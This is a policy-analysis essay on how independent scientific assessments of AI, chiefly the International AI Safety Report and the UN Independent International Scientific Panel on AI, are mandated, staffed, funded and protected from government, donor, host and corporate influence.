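# How Independent Scientific Assessments Can Inform Intergovernmental AI Processes

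## What scientific assessments are and how they reach governments

A scientific assessment is a structured expert judgement of what existing research shows, prepared for decision-makers. It contains no new research. Governments have used such assessments for decades in talks on climate change, the ozone layer, biodiversity and chemicals, and since 2024 they have also had them for artificial intelligence (AI). The two most prominent international assessments of AI are the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), which the United Kingdom commissioned after a summit in 2023, and the one from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly appointed in February 2026. Both feed into intergovernmental processes, which are ongoing series of meetings where states discuss or negotiate.

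### How an assessment differs from research, advice and regulation

A research paper usually reports one inquiry. In research on how AI affects jobs, for example, one team of economists found a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among US workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Another team, using Danish data, found effects near zero on employment, hours and wages. A minister who reads only one of these papers could draw the wrong conclusion. In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) compared the two results and took the gap as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. It then listed labour markets among the subjects on which current research allows no clear conclusion, a judgement that neither paper could have supported alone.

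In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani (2025) distinguishes three activities that people tend to conflate: generating evidence, synthesising it, and forming a consensus among scientists about what it means. Writing before the UN Panel took shape, he considers the Safety Report the best synthesis available for AI policy but argues that nobody had built a process for forming consensus. An assessment can record agreement where scientists already agree, but this does not mean that scientists outside the author team have deliberated and settled the matter.

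Advice goes further than assessment because it recommends a course of action. Before the UN Panel, the UN had an advisory group, the Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, which worked from 2023 to 2024 and ended by proposing both a scientific panel and a global dialogue. In its *FAQ*, the United Nations contrasts that temporary, policy-oriented group with the UN Panel, a standing body whose reports should be relevant to policy without prescribing it. This distinction is hard to maintain in practice. In its first report, the UN Panel comes close to advice, though mildly, when it states that "proactive investment is needed" for the languages and cultures that AI systems leave out, and when it describes a UN-based platform as a promising place for developers, states and scientists to talk.

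Scientific assessments don't have the legal force of a regulator's decision. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in June 2026, a directive from the US Department of Commerce compelled the company Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days. If the UN Panel published a finding that a model is dangerous, the developer would have no duty to respond. An assessment has influence only if officials read it and believe it.

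### The Safety Report

The British government announced the Safety Report at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025, shortly before that year's summit in Paris, according to the UK government's web page *International AI Safety Report* (2024, since updated). By Bommasani's count, 96 experts took part in the full edition.

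Governments have a limited role. They nominate members of an Expert Advisory Panel, which advises the chair. The UK government lists 30 countries on the panel, along with representatives of the European Union, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). For the second edition, published in February 2026, 29 countries nominated members and more than 100 experts contributed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) states that the experts had full discretion over the content.

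The report covers a fairly narrow subject, general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do or adapt to a wide variety of tasks. It focuses on what these systems can do, what risks they bring, and how developers and others can manage those risks. It is written for policymakers. Australia's Department of Industry notes in *International AI safety report 2026* (2025, updated June 2026) that the report makes no specific policy recommendations.

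### The UN Panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the UN Panel by consensus on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The resolution gives the Panel a wider subject than the other assessment has. It covers the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI but excludes military uses. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected as co-chairs Bengio, who therefore leads both assessments, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

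The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, four months after that meeting. The report covers seven domains, including the economy, security, human rights, child safety and AI governance. It is written for all UN member states, including the many that have no laboratory or agency able to examine an advanced model. According to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, the co-chairs described the report as a common baseline for all governments, not only those of the few countries where companies develop AI.

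Resolution 79/325 also established the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue), where the UN Panel presents its annual report. The Global Dialogue is a yearly meeting of up to two days that alternates between Geneva and New York. Governments attend with companies, researchers and civil society groups to compare approaches and discuss cooperation, but the meeting has no power to regulate. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, less than a week after the report came out.

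The UN General Assembly gave the co-chairs of the second Global Dialogue, due in New York in May 2027, the extra task of consulting governments and seeking "common understandings" on the priorities for international AI governance. Those understandings will go into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement on digital cooperation that led to the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue. In the same review, the General Assembly may decide whether either continues.

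### The AI summits

The Safety Report reaches governments through a different route, the series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Heads of government, company executives and researchers attend, and some summits have ended in public commitments by states and companies. No treaty or resolution sets a fixed agenda for the series, so priorities can shift from one meeting to the next. Bommasani illustrates this with two American vice presidents. In 2023 Kamala Harris spoke of addressing the full range of AI risks. In Paris in 2025 J.D. Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. A safety assessment that governments had requested in 2023, when risk was a priority, therefore reached a meeting where at least one important delegation wanted to discuss opportunity instead.

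### Older models: the IPCC and IPBES

Designers of AI assessments most often mention the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, as an example. Its member governments set the rules of procedure in a plenary, help choose the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers. They also elect a leadership group, the bureau, which selects authors from nominations by governments and organisations, considering expertise, region, gender and discipline. The authors are volunteers, and they remain responsible for judging the evidence. They work in three groups, which cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts and ways of limiting it. The IPCC has completed six full assessments. According to Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, a cycle takes six to seven years.

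The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) follows the same pattern, with a plenary of member states, a bureau and expert authors. Its cycles take about three years.

### Four kinds of independence

An assessment is independent if its authors can decide what the evidence shows without direction from anyone with a stake in the answer. Four groups have such a stake, and an assessment can be well protected from one group but exposed to another.

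Governments may want a finding softened because it embarrasses them or weakens their negotiating position. Members of the UN Panel serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. IPCC authors also make their own scientific judgements, but government delegates then go through the summary line by line. Tucker and colleagues regard this as the most serious problem for the IPCC's independence.

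*Companies.* AI developers employ many of the leading experts and hold much of the data. Tony Oweke, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. He recalls wide agreement that the UN Panel should be protected from large technology companies, but by his count, four of its 40 members have their main jobs at such companies in the United States. Even an expert with no company ties would have to rely on test results that developers choose to release.

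Donors can influence an assessment without editing it, by favouring one topic or declining to renew a grant. The UN Panel lists its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund. Tucker and colleagues object that the list omits the amounts and conditions of the funding, though they say they see no evidence of capture.

The organisation that hosts an assessment provides staff, meeting rooms and a publisher, but it also has its own interests. UN agencies compete for AI mandates and for a shrinking pool of donor money, according to Oweke, so governments wanted the UN to handle only administration and logistics. The UN describes the secretariat's role as enabling and says that the UN does not review or approve the findings.

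Protecting an assessment in one way can leave it less protected in another. The General Assembly asked for secretariat support within existing resources and invited voluntary contributions. An assessment funded this way takes little from its host's budget but probably has to rely more on donors.

### Credibility, legitimacy and relevance

Governments may ignore an assessment even if it is independent in all four respects. The usual framework for explaining why comes from David Cash, William Clark and their colleagues, who studied how scientific information reaches decision makers in water management, El Niño forecasting, agricultural research and fisheries. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002) set out three tests, and the journal article *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) made them widely known.

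- **Credibility** is whether the user thinks the information meets standards of scientific plausibility and technical adequacy. Most users cannot check this themselves, so they go by who took part, how the work proceeded and whether the organisation has been right before.
- **Legitimacy** is whether the user thinks the process was fair and took account of different values, interests and circumstances.
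- **Relevance** (the authors' word is salience) is whether the information bears on a choice the user actually faces. Good information fails this test when it comes too late or too early, or at the wrong scale.

Cash and colleagues give one example of a failure of salience and one of legitimacy, neither of which concerned the quality of the science. The Global Biodiversity Assessment addressed questions of little interest to the parties to the biodiversity convention, its main intended audience, and they largely ignored it. In the IPCC's early years, participants from developing countries began to question the process because it included too few scientists and perspectives from the developing world.

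Relevance, credibility and legitimacy are all judgements that people make, so the same document can pass with one audience and fail with another. In the dispute over a shrinking aquifer under the American Great Plains, state officials could trust a survey by the state's own geologists, while local landowners objected that the geologists did not know conditions on their land. This difficulty is much greater for an assessment meant for 193 UN member states. Doing well on two of the tests does not make up for failing the third. *From regional climate models to usable information* likewise states that information has to be sufficiently relevant, credible and legitimate all at once.

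A measure that helps with one test can hurt on another, as the negotiations over the UN Panel showed. The developing countries' bloc wanted more say in nominating experts and a modest channel through which governments could guide the panel's administration and governance. These changes would have increased the panel's legitimacy by giving governments more reason to regard the process as fair and as their own. Countries of the global North opposed any such channel because governments might use it to influence the experts, which would have reduced the panel's credibility. Both sides had a point, and the resolution did not include the channel.

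Such conflicts can sometimes be avoided. Including scientists from regions that an assessment has neglected can add missing knowledge, improve the questions and make the process fairer at the same time. It can also help to involve different groups at different stages. The US National Assessment of Climate Change began with regional groups of stakeholders who helped set the agenda, then left the later analysis to a more select group of experts. But Cash and colleagues say they found no formula for the right balance, and their case studies come from environmental and agricultural problems, where the facts tend to change more slowly than in AI. The three tests are more useful for finding out why an assessment failed than for predicting that one will succeed.

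### The decisions from mandate to use

Setting up an assessment involves a series of choices, and the early ones limit the later ones. The sponsor settles the mandate and decides who appoints the experts. The next choices concern money, staff and rules on conflicts of interest. The authors need a policy on which evidence to admit, including evidence from AI companies, and a way to report disagreement among themselves and in the field. Someone must decide whether governments may comment on the text, or even change it. The last choices are when to publish, how to present the findings to delegates who may have only days to absorb them, and how the assessment should relate to others on the same subject.

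UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 fixed the number of experts on the UN Panel and their three-year term, and required them to disclose conflicts of interest. It asked for one report a year plus thematic briefs, which are short papers on single issues, and provided for the co-chairs to hear member states' views up to twice a year. The resolution left most working methods unspecified. It contains no standard for admitting evidence and no method for recording dissent, and it does not mention the Safety Report. According to Oweke, governments could not agree on a fuller set of principles and adopted a vague text because it was politically expedient. Plenaries of member states write the rules for the IPCC and IPBES, but the UN Panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs had to work out procedures while the first report was already under way.

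## Setting the mandate and appointing the experts

### Who founds the body

Whoever founds an assessment faces a trade-off between speed and broad consent. Britain founded the Safety Report alone and published an interim version six months after announcing it. Member states agreed to create the UN Panel in September 2024, and its first report came out just over 21 months later, after eight months spent negotiating a four-page resolution.

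The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain ran the talks as co-facilitators, drafting the text and looking for wording that everyone could accept. The calendar on the UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue* page lists a first consultation in January 2025, a first text (the "zero draft") on 19 March, five readings of that text, and four revisions by 17 July. With the fourth revision, the two ambassadors, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), opened a silence procedure, under which the text would count as agreed unless a delegation objected by one o'clock the next afternoon. At least one delegation probably objected, because the UN's *Letter from the President of the General Assembly* (2025) lists a fifth revision, dated 1 August, alongside the final draft.

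The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August. The United States let the resolution pass, although that same morning, according to the UN (2025) summary of the meeting, it demanded a vote on an unrelated text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States and cast the only vote against that text. Six months later, the United States objected to the Panel.

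### What negotiators changed

The zero draft described a different body. The International Chamber of Commerce reproduced the draft's 23 operative paragraphs beside its own comments (ICC, 2025). *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), by CADE, a civil-society project that followed the talks, summarised the first revision.

| | Zero draft, 19 March 2025 | First revision, 15 May 2025 | Resolution 79/325, 26 August 2025 |
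|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Expert Committee of 20, Advisory Committee of 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Who appoints them | The Secretary-General (experts) and the General Assembly (advisers) | An appointment committee: 10 people elected by governments, 10 named by the Secretary-General | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Chairs | Two, named by the Secretary-General | Two, with three vice-chairs, from the five regional groups | Two, elected by the members, with up to three vice-chairs |
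| Standing body of states | None | A "Plenary on AI" meeting twice a year | None |
| Terms | Three years, renewable once, with staggered starts | Three years | Three years |

The two proposed committees were dropped early, and few people will regret it. Twenty experts would have controlled all the output while 40 elected advisers contributed, which would probably have led to disputes over whose report it was.

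The loss of staggered terms may matter more. Under the zero draft, the first Expert Committee would have served two years so that later appointments overlapped, and members could have served a second term. The resolution has no such provision. All 40 terms end on 11 February 2029, so unless the General Assembly reappoints some of the members, the Panel will lose everything they have learned about running it.

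### What the experts may study

Early plans had the Panel doing more than reviewing existing research. The UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), an outline the co-facilitators wrote in February, included horizon scanning, early warnings about fast-moving technologies, and "targeted research" on gaps in countries' capacity. The Group of 77 and China (the G77), the bloc of developing countries that Tony Oweke represented, also wanted the Panel to be able to commission studies. But the ICC, which represents businesses, objected to the phrase "undertaking analysis" in the zero draft and asked for a clear statement that the Panel does no new research.

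Business largely got what it wanted. The resolution confines the Panel to "synthesizing and analysing existing research", which most limits what it can do for countries with the least research. If nobody has measured how AI affects farm work in a given country, the Panel can only report the gap. The mandate also includes no early-warning function, although the United Nations still describes the Panel as an "early-warning system". Because the Panel depends on published research, it cannot warn of a problem before researchers do.

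#### The military exclusion

The zero draft's operative paragraphs do not mention military AI, and negotiators excluded it in later drafts. In the UN General Assembly's second revision, of 4 June, they only described the Global Digital Compact as an agreement about "the non-military domain". In the third revision, three weeks later, they wrote that the resolution "does not touch" the development or use of AI for military purposes. In July they extended this exclusion to the activities of the Panel and the Global Dialogue, and that wording remains in the final text.

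The rule clearly bars the Panel from assessing a weapon that selects its own targets. Autonomous weapons, AI-assisted targeting and the use of AI in military command therefore fell outside the July 2026 report. None of the Panel's seven working groups focused on military use, although one covered security.

General-purpose systems are harder to classify. A model that finds flaws in software can serve a criminal gang, a bank's defenders or an army's cyber unit, and only the last use is clearly off limits. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) warned during the talks that the limit could exclude many systems with both civilian and military uses, including some that affect human rights. Negotiators put the limit in the opening paragraph but left "military purposes" undefined, so the experts have to decide case by case what it excludes. They could interpret it narrowly,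 studying what a system can do and leaving out only what armed forces do with it, but a nervous panel could just as easily drop the whole subject.

Excluding military matters from the mandate probably made consensus easier, since governments guard them more closely than almost anything else. But a delegate who consults the Panel's findings on security gets an account of the dangers that leaves out armed forces, and may take the omission as a sign that the military dangers are small. The remedy is to state the exclusion next to the security findings as well as in a section on the mandate.

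#### "Policy-relevant but non-prescriptive"

The second scope rule is that the report must be policy-relevant but non-prescriptive. The first revision called for a "policy-relevant" report, and negotiators added the non-prescriptive requirement in June, as CADE noted in *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). In principle the distinction is clear enough, since "countries that did X saw fewer accidents" is a finding and "countries should do X" is a prescription.

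Governments did not agree on what they had asked the Panel to produce. The UN's *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic transcript, records what they said when the co-chairs briefed the General Assembly on 19 June 2026. Uruguay, speaking for the G77, asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations". Brazil said it expected recommendations based on evidence. India endorsed the G77 statement and then told the Panel to avoid policy prescription. The European Union asked how the experts would stay within their mandate when communicating a finding that clearly called for government action.

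Yoshua Bengio answered that the Panel makes no recommendations. He argued that weighing values and preferences is the Global Dialogue's job, and that a panel that took it on would quickly become politicised. But his co-chair, Maria Ressa, had made a vague recommendation in her opening statement at the same meeting, when she told delegates that "the window to act is open" and that the Panel was asking them to use it. The July report contains similar lapses, such as its call for investment in neglected languages.

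The rule against making recommendations is still useful because it gives the co-chairs a reason to refuse when a bloc asks for recommendations that suit it, and it lets governments that disagree about policy accept the same findings. It works less well for countries with few specialists of their own. They most need help getting from a finding to a decision, which may be why the G77 kept asking for it.

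### Who sets the questions

The changes of wording reflected a dispute over how close governments should be to the experts. Oweke describes the channel for government guidance that developing countries sought as a "tenuous link", but their bloc, the G77, asked for a good deal more in its own papers from early 2025. In its *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025), delivered on 19 February, the G77 supported a governance model "akin to the IPCC". In March it specified a plenary of government representatives, a bureau elected by member states, and working groups of independent scientists chosen on merit. Oweke may be describing the bloc's position after months of retreat.

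These countries argued that a body making claims about the whole world needs the whole world's consent. Most of them do not build advanced AI systems and cannot inspect them. A plenary would have given these countries a standing vote on which questions the experts took up and who led the work. The March statement would have kept the scientists in the working groups independent, so the countries were seeking control of the institution more than of its findings. But the two are hard to separate, because whoever chooses the questions can leave out an awkward one. In the IPCC, the plenary that chooses the questions also approves the summaries line by line.

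Global North countries opposed any link because they feared this, and the European Union said at the adoption that it had consistently put the Panel's scientific independence first. They could point to the IPCC, whose reports take years and, as Oweke himself notes, have become harder to approve as climate change has become more politicised.

Both camps appealed to legitimacy but meant different things by it. For the G77, legitimacy came from governments taking part. The European Union told the General Assembly in February 2026 that the Panel's excellence and independence would be "essential to its legitimacy". The disagreement is about whose acceptance counts, so evidence can't settle it.

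The first revision was an attempt at a compromise. It proposed a Plenary on AI, a subsidiary of the General Assembly, that would discuss the Panel's work, give the Panel input, and elect half of the committee that appointed the experts. Three weeks later, a new draft removed both the plenary and the committee. The G77 said it could not support the text. On the other side, Global Partners Digital complained that the appointment of experts had become too dependent on states.

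Governments ended up with a modest role, in which the Secretary-General must give "due consideration" to their nominations and the co-chairs must come to the General Assembly up to twice a year to hear their views. The phrase "due consideration" was missing from the UN General Assembly's fourth revision but was restored before adoption. When the G77 joined the consensus, it warned the others not to mistake its flexibility for a willingness to give up its priorities, including participation in nominations and a strong intergovernmental framework.

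The Panel therefore sets its own questions. Its members chose the themes of their seven working groups by asking which subjects mattered most for policy. Governments can lobby the experts, but the experts may ignore their requests. China urged them to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", India asked for equal attention to opportunities, and the European Union proposed nine topics for thematic briefs, from children to cybersecurity. In an IPCC-style plenary, governments would have negotiated an outline from such requests.

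The first hearing was weaker still because it took place 12 days before publication, too late to change the report. A hearing soon after the experts were appointed, before they settled on their themes, would have barely reduced their independence and would have given governments a real chance to say what they needed to know.

### Who writes the rules

Rules of procedure determine who may see a draft, how the group decides, and what happens to a member who disagrees. States wrote the IPCC and IPBES rules, which cover conflicts of interest, the preparation and approval of reports, and the role of the experts, and a bureau administers them. By contrast, Oweke points out, the UN Panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs must both make the rules and apply them.

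On the day the experts were appointed, Britain's representative urged them to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish the result, according to the UN (2026) summary of the meeting.

The experts did agree on a way of working. Bengio explained it to the General Assembly in June:

- Members ranked the working groups and joined those where they could contribute most. Each group had a volunteer facilitator, who kept it on schedule but had no additional say.
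- Every member could read any group's drafts and attend its meetings, and the whole Panel met weekly.
- A small editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, dealt with urgent decisions about the text. It grew out of a meeting in Madrid in April.
- At the end, each member could approve the report or refuse. A refusal would appear at the end of the report but could not block it.

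These arrangements are sensible, but delegates heard about them from a speaker at the meeting. At that same meeting, four months after the appointments, the European Union still had to ask how the Panel managed conflicts of interest and settled scientific disagreements. The United Nations' FAQ covers disclosure and the role of the secretariat but has no rules on drafting, voting or dissent. The Panel does not appear to have published a rulebook since its July report.

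The main argument for leaving the rules to the experts is that it saves time. They delivered a report less than five months after their appointment. The governments had spent eight months agreeing on four pages and were unlikely to have agreed on detailed procedures any faster. Each rule would also have given some delegation a chance to insert a government veto.

Outsiders are less able to check the Panel's process. If a government dislikes a finding, neither it nor the Panel can show whether the Panel followed its rules. Rules made during the work also raise suspicions that earlier ones would not. The experts worked out the final sign-off procedure in Madrid, after asking what would happen if one member objected strongly enough to hold up everything. By then drafting was close, and they could guess who might object and to what. Nobody used the procedure, so it remains untested.

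Granting Britain's request would address most of these concerns without a plenary. The experts would still write the rules, but they would settle them before drafting begins and publish them. Governments could then comment but not vote. The Panel has time to do this because the first full annual report is not due until 2027.

### Who picks the experts

The call for applications was open from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 candidates from over 140 countries. About one in 65 got a place. Secretary-General António Guterres sent the General Assembly a list of 40 people, 19 women and 21 men, from all five UN regions and, by Ressa's count, 33 countries.

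The first revision of the resolution would have had an independent appointment committee narrow the field of candidates. The G77 had already "strongly" rejected a selection committee in March because it wanted governments to elect the leadership themselves, and the second revision gave the choice to the Secretary-General. The Inquirer reported that three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, namely the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Guterres called this an independent review, but governments had wanted to confine the UN to logistics, partly because its agencies, including these, compete for AI work. The resolution required published criteria for the call, but it did not require a shortlist or reasons for choosing one qualified candidate over another.

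The limits on membership also changed between drafts. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) records a new cap of two members per nationality and a ban on UN employees. In the fourth revision, negotiators replaced the nationality cap with a limit of two members per affiliation, but the final text includes both caps.

The nationality cap most affects the United States and China, whose companies and universities employ a large share of the leading researchers. Together the two countries can hold at most four of the 40 seats. The cap sacrifices some technical depth to include members who know how AI affects places that did not build it. It does not restrict where members work, so a Brazilian at a laboratory in California counts as Brazilian. This helps explain how four members could have their main jobs at large American technology companies.

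#### The vote of February 2026

On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly appointed all 40 members of the scientific panel by 117 votes to 2. The United States, which had asked for a recorded vote, and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The count does not include the other 72 of the UN's 193 member states. Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) described the result as overwhelming.

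The American delegate called the Panel and the Global Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. She also said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and criticised the selection as "nontransparent", according to the Inquirer. More openness would have addressed the last complaint, but no change to the list of experts could have addressed the others, because they were objections to the UN dealing with AI at all. Most of the companies whose systems the Panel has to assess are American, so it needs information from a country whose government objects to its existence.

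Ukraine supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about one member, an expert nominated by Russia. Ukraine's delegate said this expert helped to run a leading state-owned bank. The General Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so a government with doubts about one name had to accept that person, abstain on all 40 or vote against all 40. Voting on the whole list stops governments from striking out critics one at a time. A short period for written objections, with a reply from the Secretary-General before the vote, would keep that protection and still bring conflicts of interest into the open.

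The UN's summary contains no explanation from Paraguay or Tunisia.

#### Choosing the chairs

Under the zero draft, the Secretary-General would have named the chairs. Negotiators instead let the members choose them, provided that one came from a developed country and one from a developing country. The members chose Bengio, of Canada, and Ressa, of the Philippines.

The British government chose Bengio to chair the Safety Report. Other governments only nominate advisers, so states did not vote on him or on the experts who write under his leadership. This let the report start quickly and avoid a public fight over names. But a government that distrusts the chair's views can complain only to the sponsor. That matters more because Bengio now leads both assessments, having been elected to lead the other one.

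## Handling money, staff and conflicts of interest

An assessment can come to favour someone's interests without anyone giving an order. A donor might pay for a workshop on one topic and not on another. An official writing up a meeting might give more space to the point that suits his agency. A scientist who works for a company might treat its way of testing models as normal because she uses it every day. None of them need intend anything improper, and a rule against taking instructions would not stop them. The assessment therefore needs separate safeguards for donors, staff and members.

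### Where the money comes from

The General Assembly created the UN Panel without giving it a budget. When António Guterres presented his list of experts in February 2026, a journalist reminded him that the UN expected to run out of money in July, the month of the first Global Dialogue, and asked how it would support a panel. Guterres replied that he was sure there would be "a lot of possibilities of finding funding", according to the UN transcript.

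Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund between them supported the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with money and in-kind contributions (goods or services). In the Panel's July report, the secretariat wrote that the Panel could not have carried out its responsibilities without these donors.

Tucker and colleagues object that the list of donors omits amounts and conditions and does not separate cash from in-kind support. The amounts matter because they show how far the Panel depends on any one donor. If the four donors gave equal shares, the Panel could probably survive losing one, but if one donor gave four-fifths of the total, the secretariat would have good reason to worry about displeasing that donor. Conditions matter because they can influence which subjects the Panel studies. A grant for the Panel's general work lets the experts choose the subject, while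 a grant for a brief on child safety gives that subject priority.

Some of the missing details may be harmless. The experts met in Madrid in April, so Spain's contribution may have included the meeting itself. An itemised list would show whether it did.

Tucker and colleagues also find it awkward that three high-income governments and a private fund with roots in technology wealth are paying for a body that warns about the concentration of AI power in rich countries and firms. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". A donor that has invested in an AI company gains when the company does well, and a list of donors does not reveal such investments. Such a tie would not show that anyone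 changed a finding.

The critics have ties of their own. Tech Policy Press, which published the article by Tucker and colleagues, has received grants from the Omidyar Network. Virginia Dignum, one of the article's writers, sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel. Tech Policy Press printed both facts under the article, so readers can take them into account.

### Pooled funding

Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to use ring-fenced or pooled contributions. The host can spend ring-fenced money only on the Panel. In a pooled fund, all donors pay into one account and someone other than the donors decides how to spend it. A government could then no longer pay for a particular brief, or quietly stop paying for a subject it disliked.

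The principle is to separate whoever pays from whoever evaluates. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, apply it to a neighbouring problem, the testing of AI systems by outside organisations. AI companies now choose and pay their own testers, which gives the testers a reason to be lenient if they want to be hired again. The paper compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that failed to get a top rating from one agency could go to another. Under its proposal, companies would pay compulsory fees into a fund, and a separately governed administrator would choose and pay the testers. Kalkar and her co-authors work in AI evaluation themselves, so they have some interest in how it is funded, but their historical examples are useful for assessments too:

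- American law requires companies to pay for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees their auditors. A company that refuses to pay faces legal action.
- The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, takes money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. Its research and review committees evaluate projects independently of the sponsors and of each other.
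- Meta initially put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on content. The trust holds the members' contracts, but the Board still relies on Meta to top up the money.

The Health Effects Institute is probably the best model for a scientific panel, because its funders have opposing interests and its scientists judge the work separately. Meta's trust shows how a donor can give up control over money it has already paid but still decide whether to give more.

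For the UN Panel, the nearest equivalent to a compulsory fee would be the UN's regular budget, to which every member state must contribute. Using it would break the link between donors and particular reports, but it would also subject the Panel's funding to annual negotiations between governments. The UN is short of cash, and its largest contributor, the United States, voted against the Panel's membership. A voluntary pool is more realistic. But with only four donors, pooling alone would change little, since each could still threaten to leave. Donors would need to commit money for several years, so that nobody could punish the Panel for one report by withholding money from the next. Someone outside the Panel's secretariat would need to manage the account.

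### Staff and the host organisation

According to Oweke, member states were unwilling during the negotiations to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and wanted to draw on a wider group of UN bodies that work on AI. The office's head, Amandeep Gill, nevertheless coordinates the secretariat. The Panel lists 21 people in the secretariat. Nine of them, including Gill, come from his office and handle coordination, fundraising, logistics and communications.

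Work like this can shape a report. Whoever summarises a long discussion strongly influences what absent members believe the group agreed. A short deadline favours the existing draft. The United Nations says it does not review the findings, which rules out the most obvious form of influence, an official striking out a sentence, but staff do most of their work long before there is a finding to approve.

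The Panel dealt with part of this problem by splitting the reporting lines of its three drafting staff. They work for the United Nations University, the UN's research institution. They answer to the university on administrative matters and to the experts on the content and language of the text. This is sensible because it keeps some distance between the drafters and the digital office.

It has gaps, though. The drafting staff must share what they produce within the secretariat, so the digital office can see drafts even though it has no right to approve them. The note on reporting lines does not cover the secretariat's nine rapporteurs, people who normally record and write up discussions. They come from five UN bodies, including UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, which are among the agencies competing for AI work. The UN's description of the secretariat also allows "substantive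 support" when the Panel asks for it, which goes beyond the logistical help that governments had in mind.

The conflict-of-interest policy of the IPCC (2024) covers authors and the professional staff of the technical support units. Employees of the central secretariat follow the ethics rules of the UN bodies that employ them. The UN mentions only members when it describes the Panel's disclosure duty.

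#### Does the host's interest show?

The July report raises a question about conflicts of interest, because a UN office responsible for digital cooperation would stand to gain from two of its ideas. The first is that AI developers, governments and scientists need a more lasting forum for their discussions. The experts found existing venues, from the AI summits to standards bodies, each "thematic, partial and ad hoc", and called a UN-based platform "one promising option" to host the dialogue. The second idea, in a box on open-source AI, is that international bodies like the UN could play a critical role in coordinating global standards.

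There are some grounds for suspicion, since the experts cited no research for either statement, although they did for most of the points around them. McNeil (2026) argues in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* that the Panel's assumptions about the spread of AI match those the UN has held for several years. In his account, the UN treats adoption as inevitable and necessary, and relies on private investment to achieve it.

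An innocent explanation fits the agreement McNeil describes at least as well. The experts presented the UN platform as a complement to the other venues, and a universal forum has obvious appeal in a report written for all member states. People who volunteer for a UN panel probably also think well of the UN. The agreement would look the same whether staff had steered the experts or the experts had already held those views.

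A record of who proposed the sentence, and what staff said about it, could settle the matter. Failing that, the Panel could have printed a note beside the passage reminding readers that the UN hosts and staffs the Panel. Tucker and colleagues go further and propose a firewall between the scientific work and the secretariat, because the digital office has its own policy aims. At a minimum, the firewall should mean that the office sees the text only after the experts have agreed on it.

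### Members' outside interests

Oweke counts four Panel members at large American technology companies, which matches the United Nations' *Panel Members* page. The page lists Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, Maximilian Nickel of Meta and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce. They come from France, Ethiopia, Germany and Italy, while both of the Panel's American members are university professors.

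The count also leaves out other business interests. Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank, apparently the tie that Ukraine objected to in February. Román Orús co-founded the company Multiverse Computing, and several of the professors have founded or co-founded firms. Jian Wang, who now runs a research laboratory in China, founded Alibaba Cloud. These details come from short biographies rather than declarations of interest, so readers can't tell who still holds shares or takes consulting fees.

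Readers of the July report can't find out whether Panel members with a commercial interest in its box on open-source AI wrote the box, read it or took no part in it. In the box, the experts credited openly available models with wide benefits and named examples from Meta, Google and Sberbank, each of which employs a Panel member. They also discussed the risks and named models from companies that employ no Panel members, such as Mistral and DeepSeek, and the passage may be perfectly fair.

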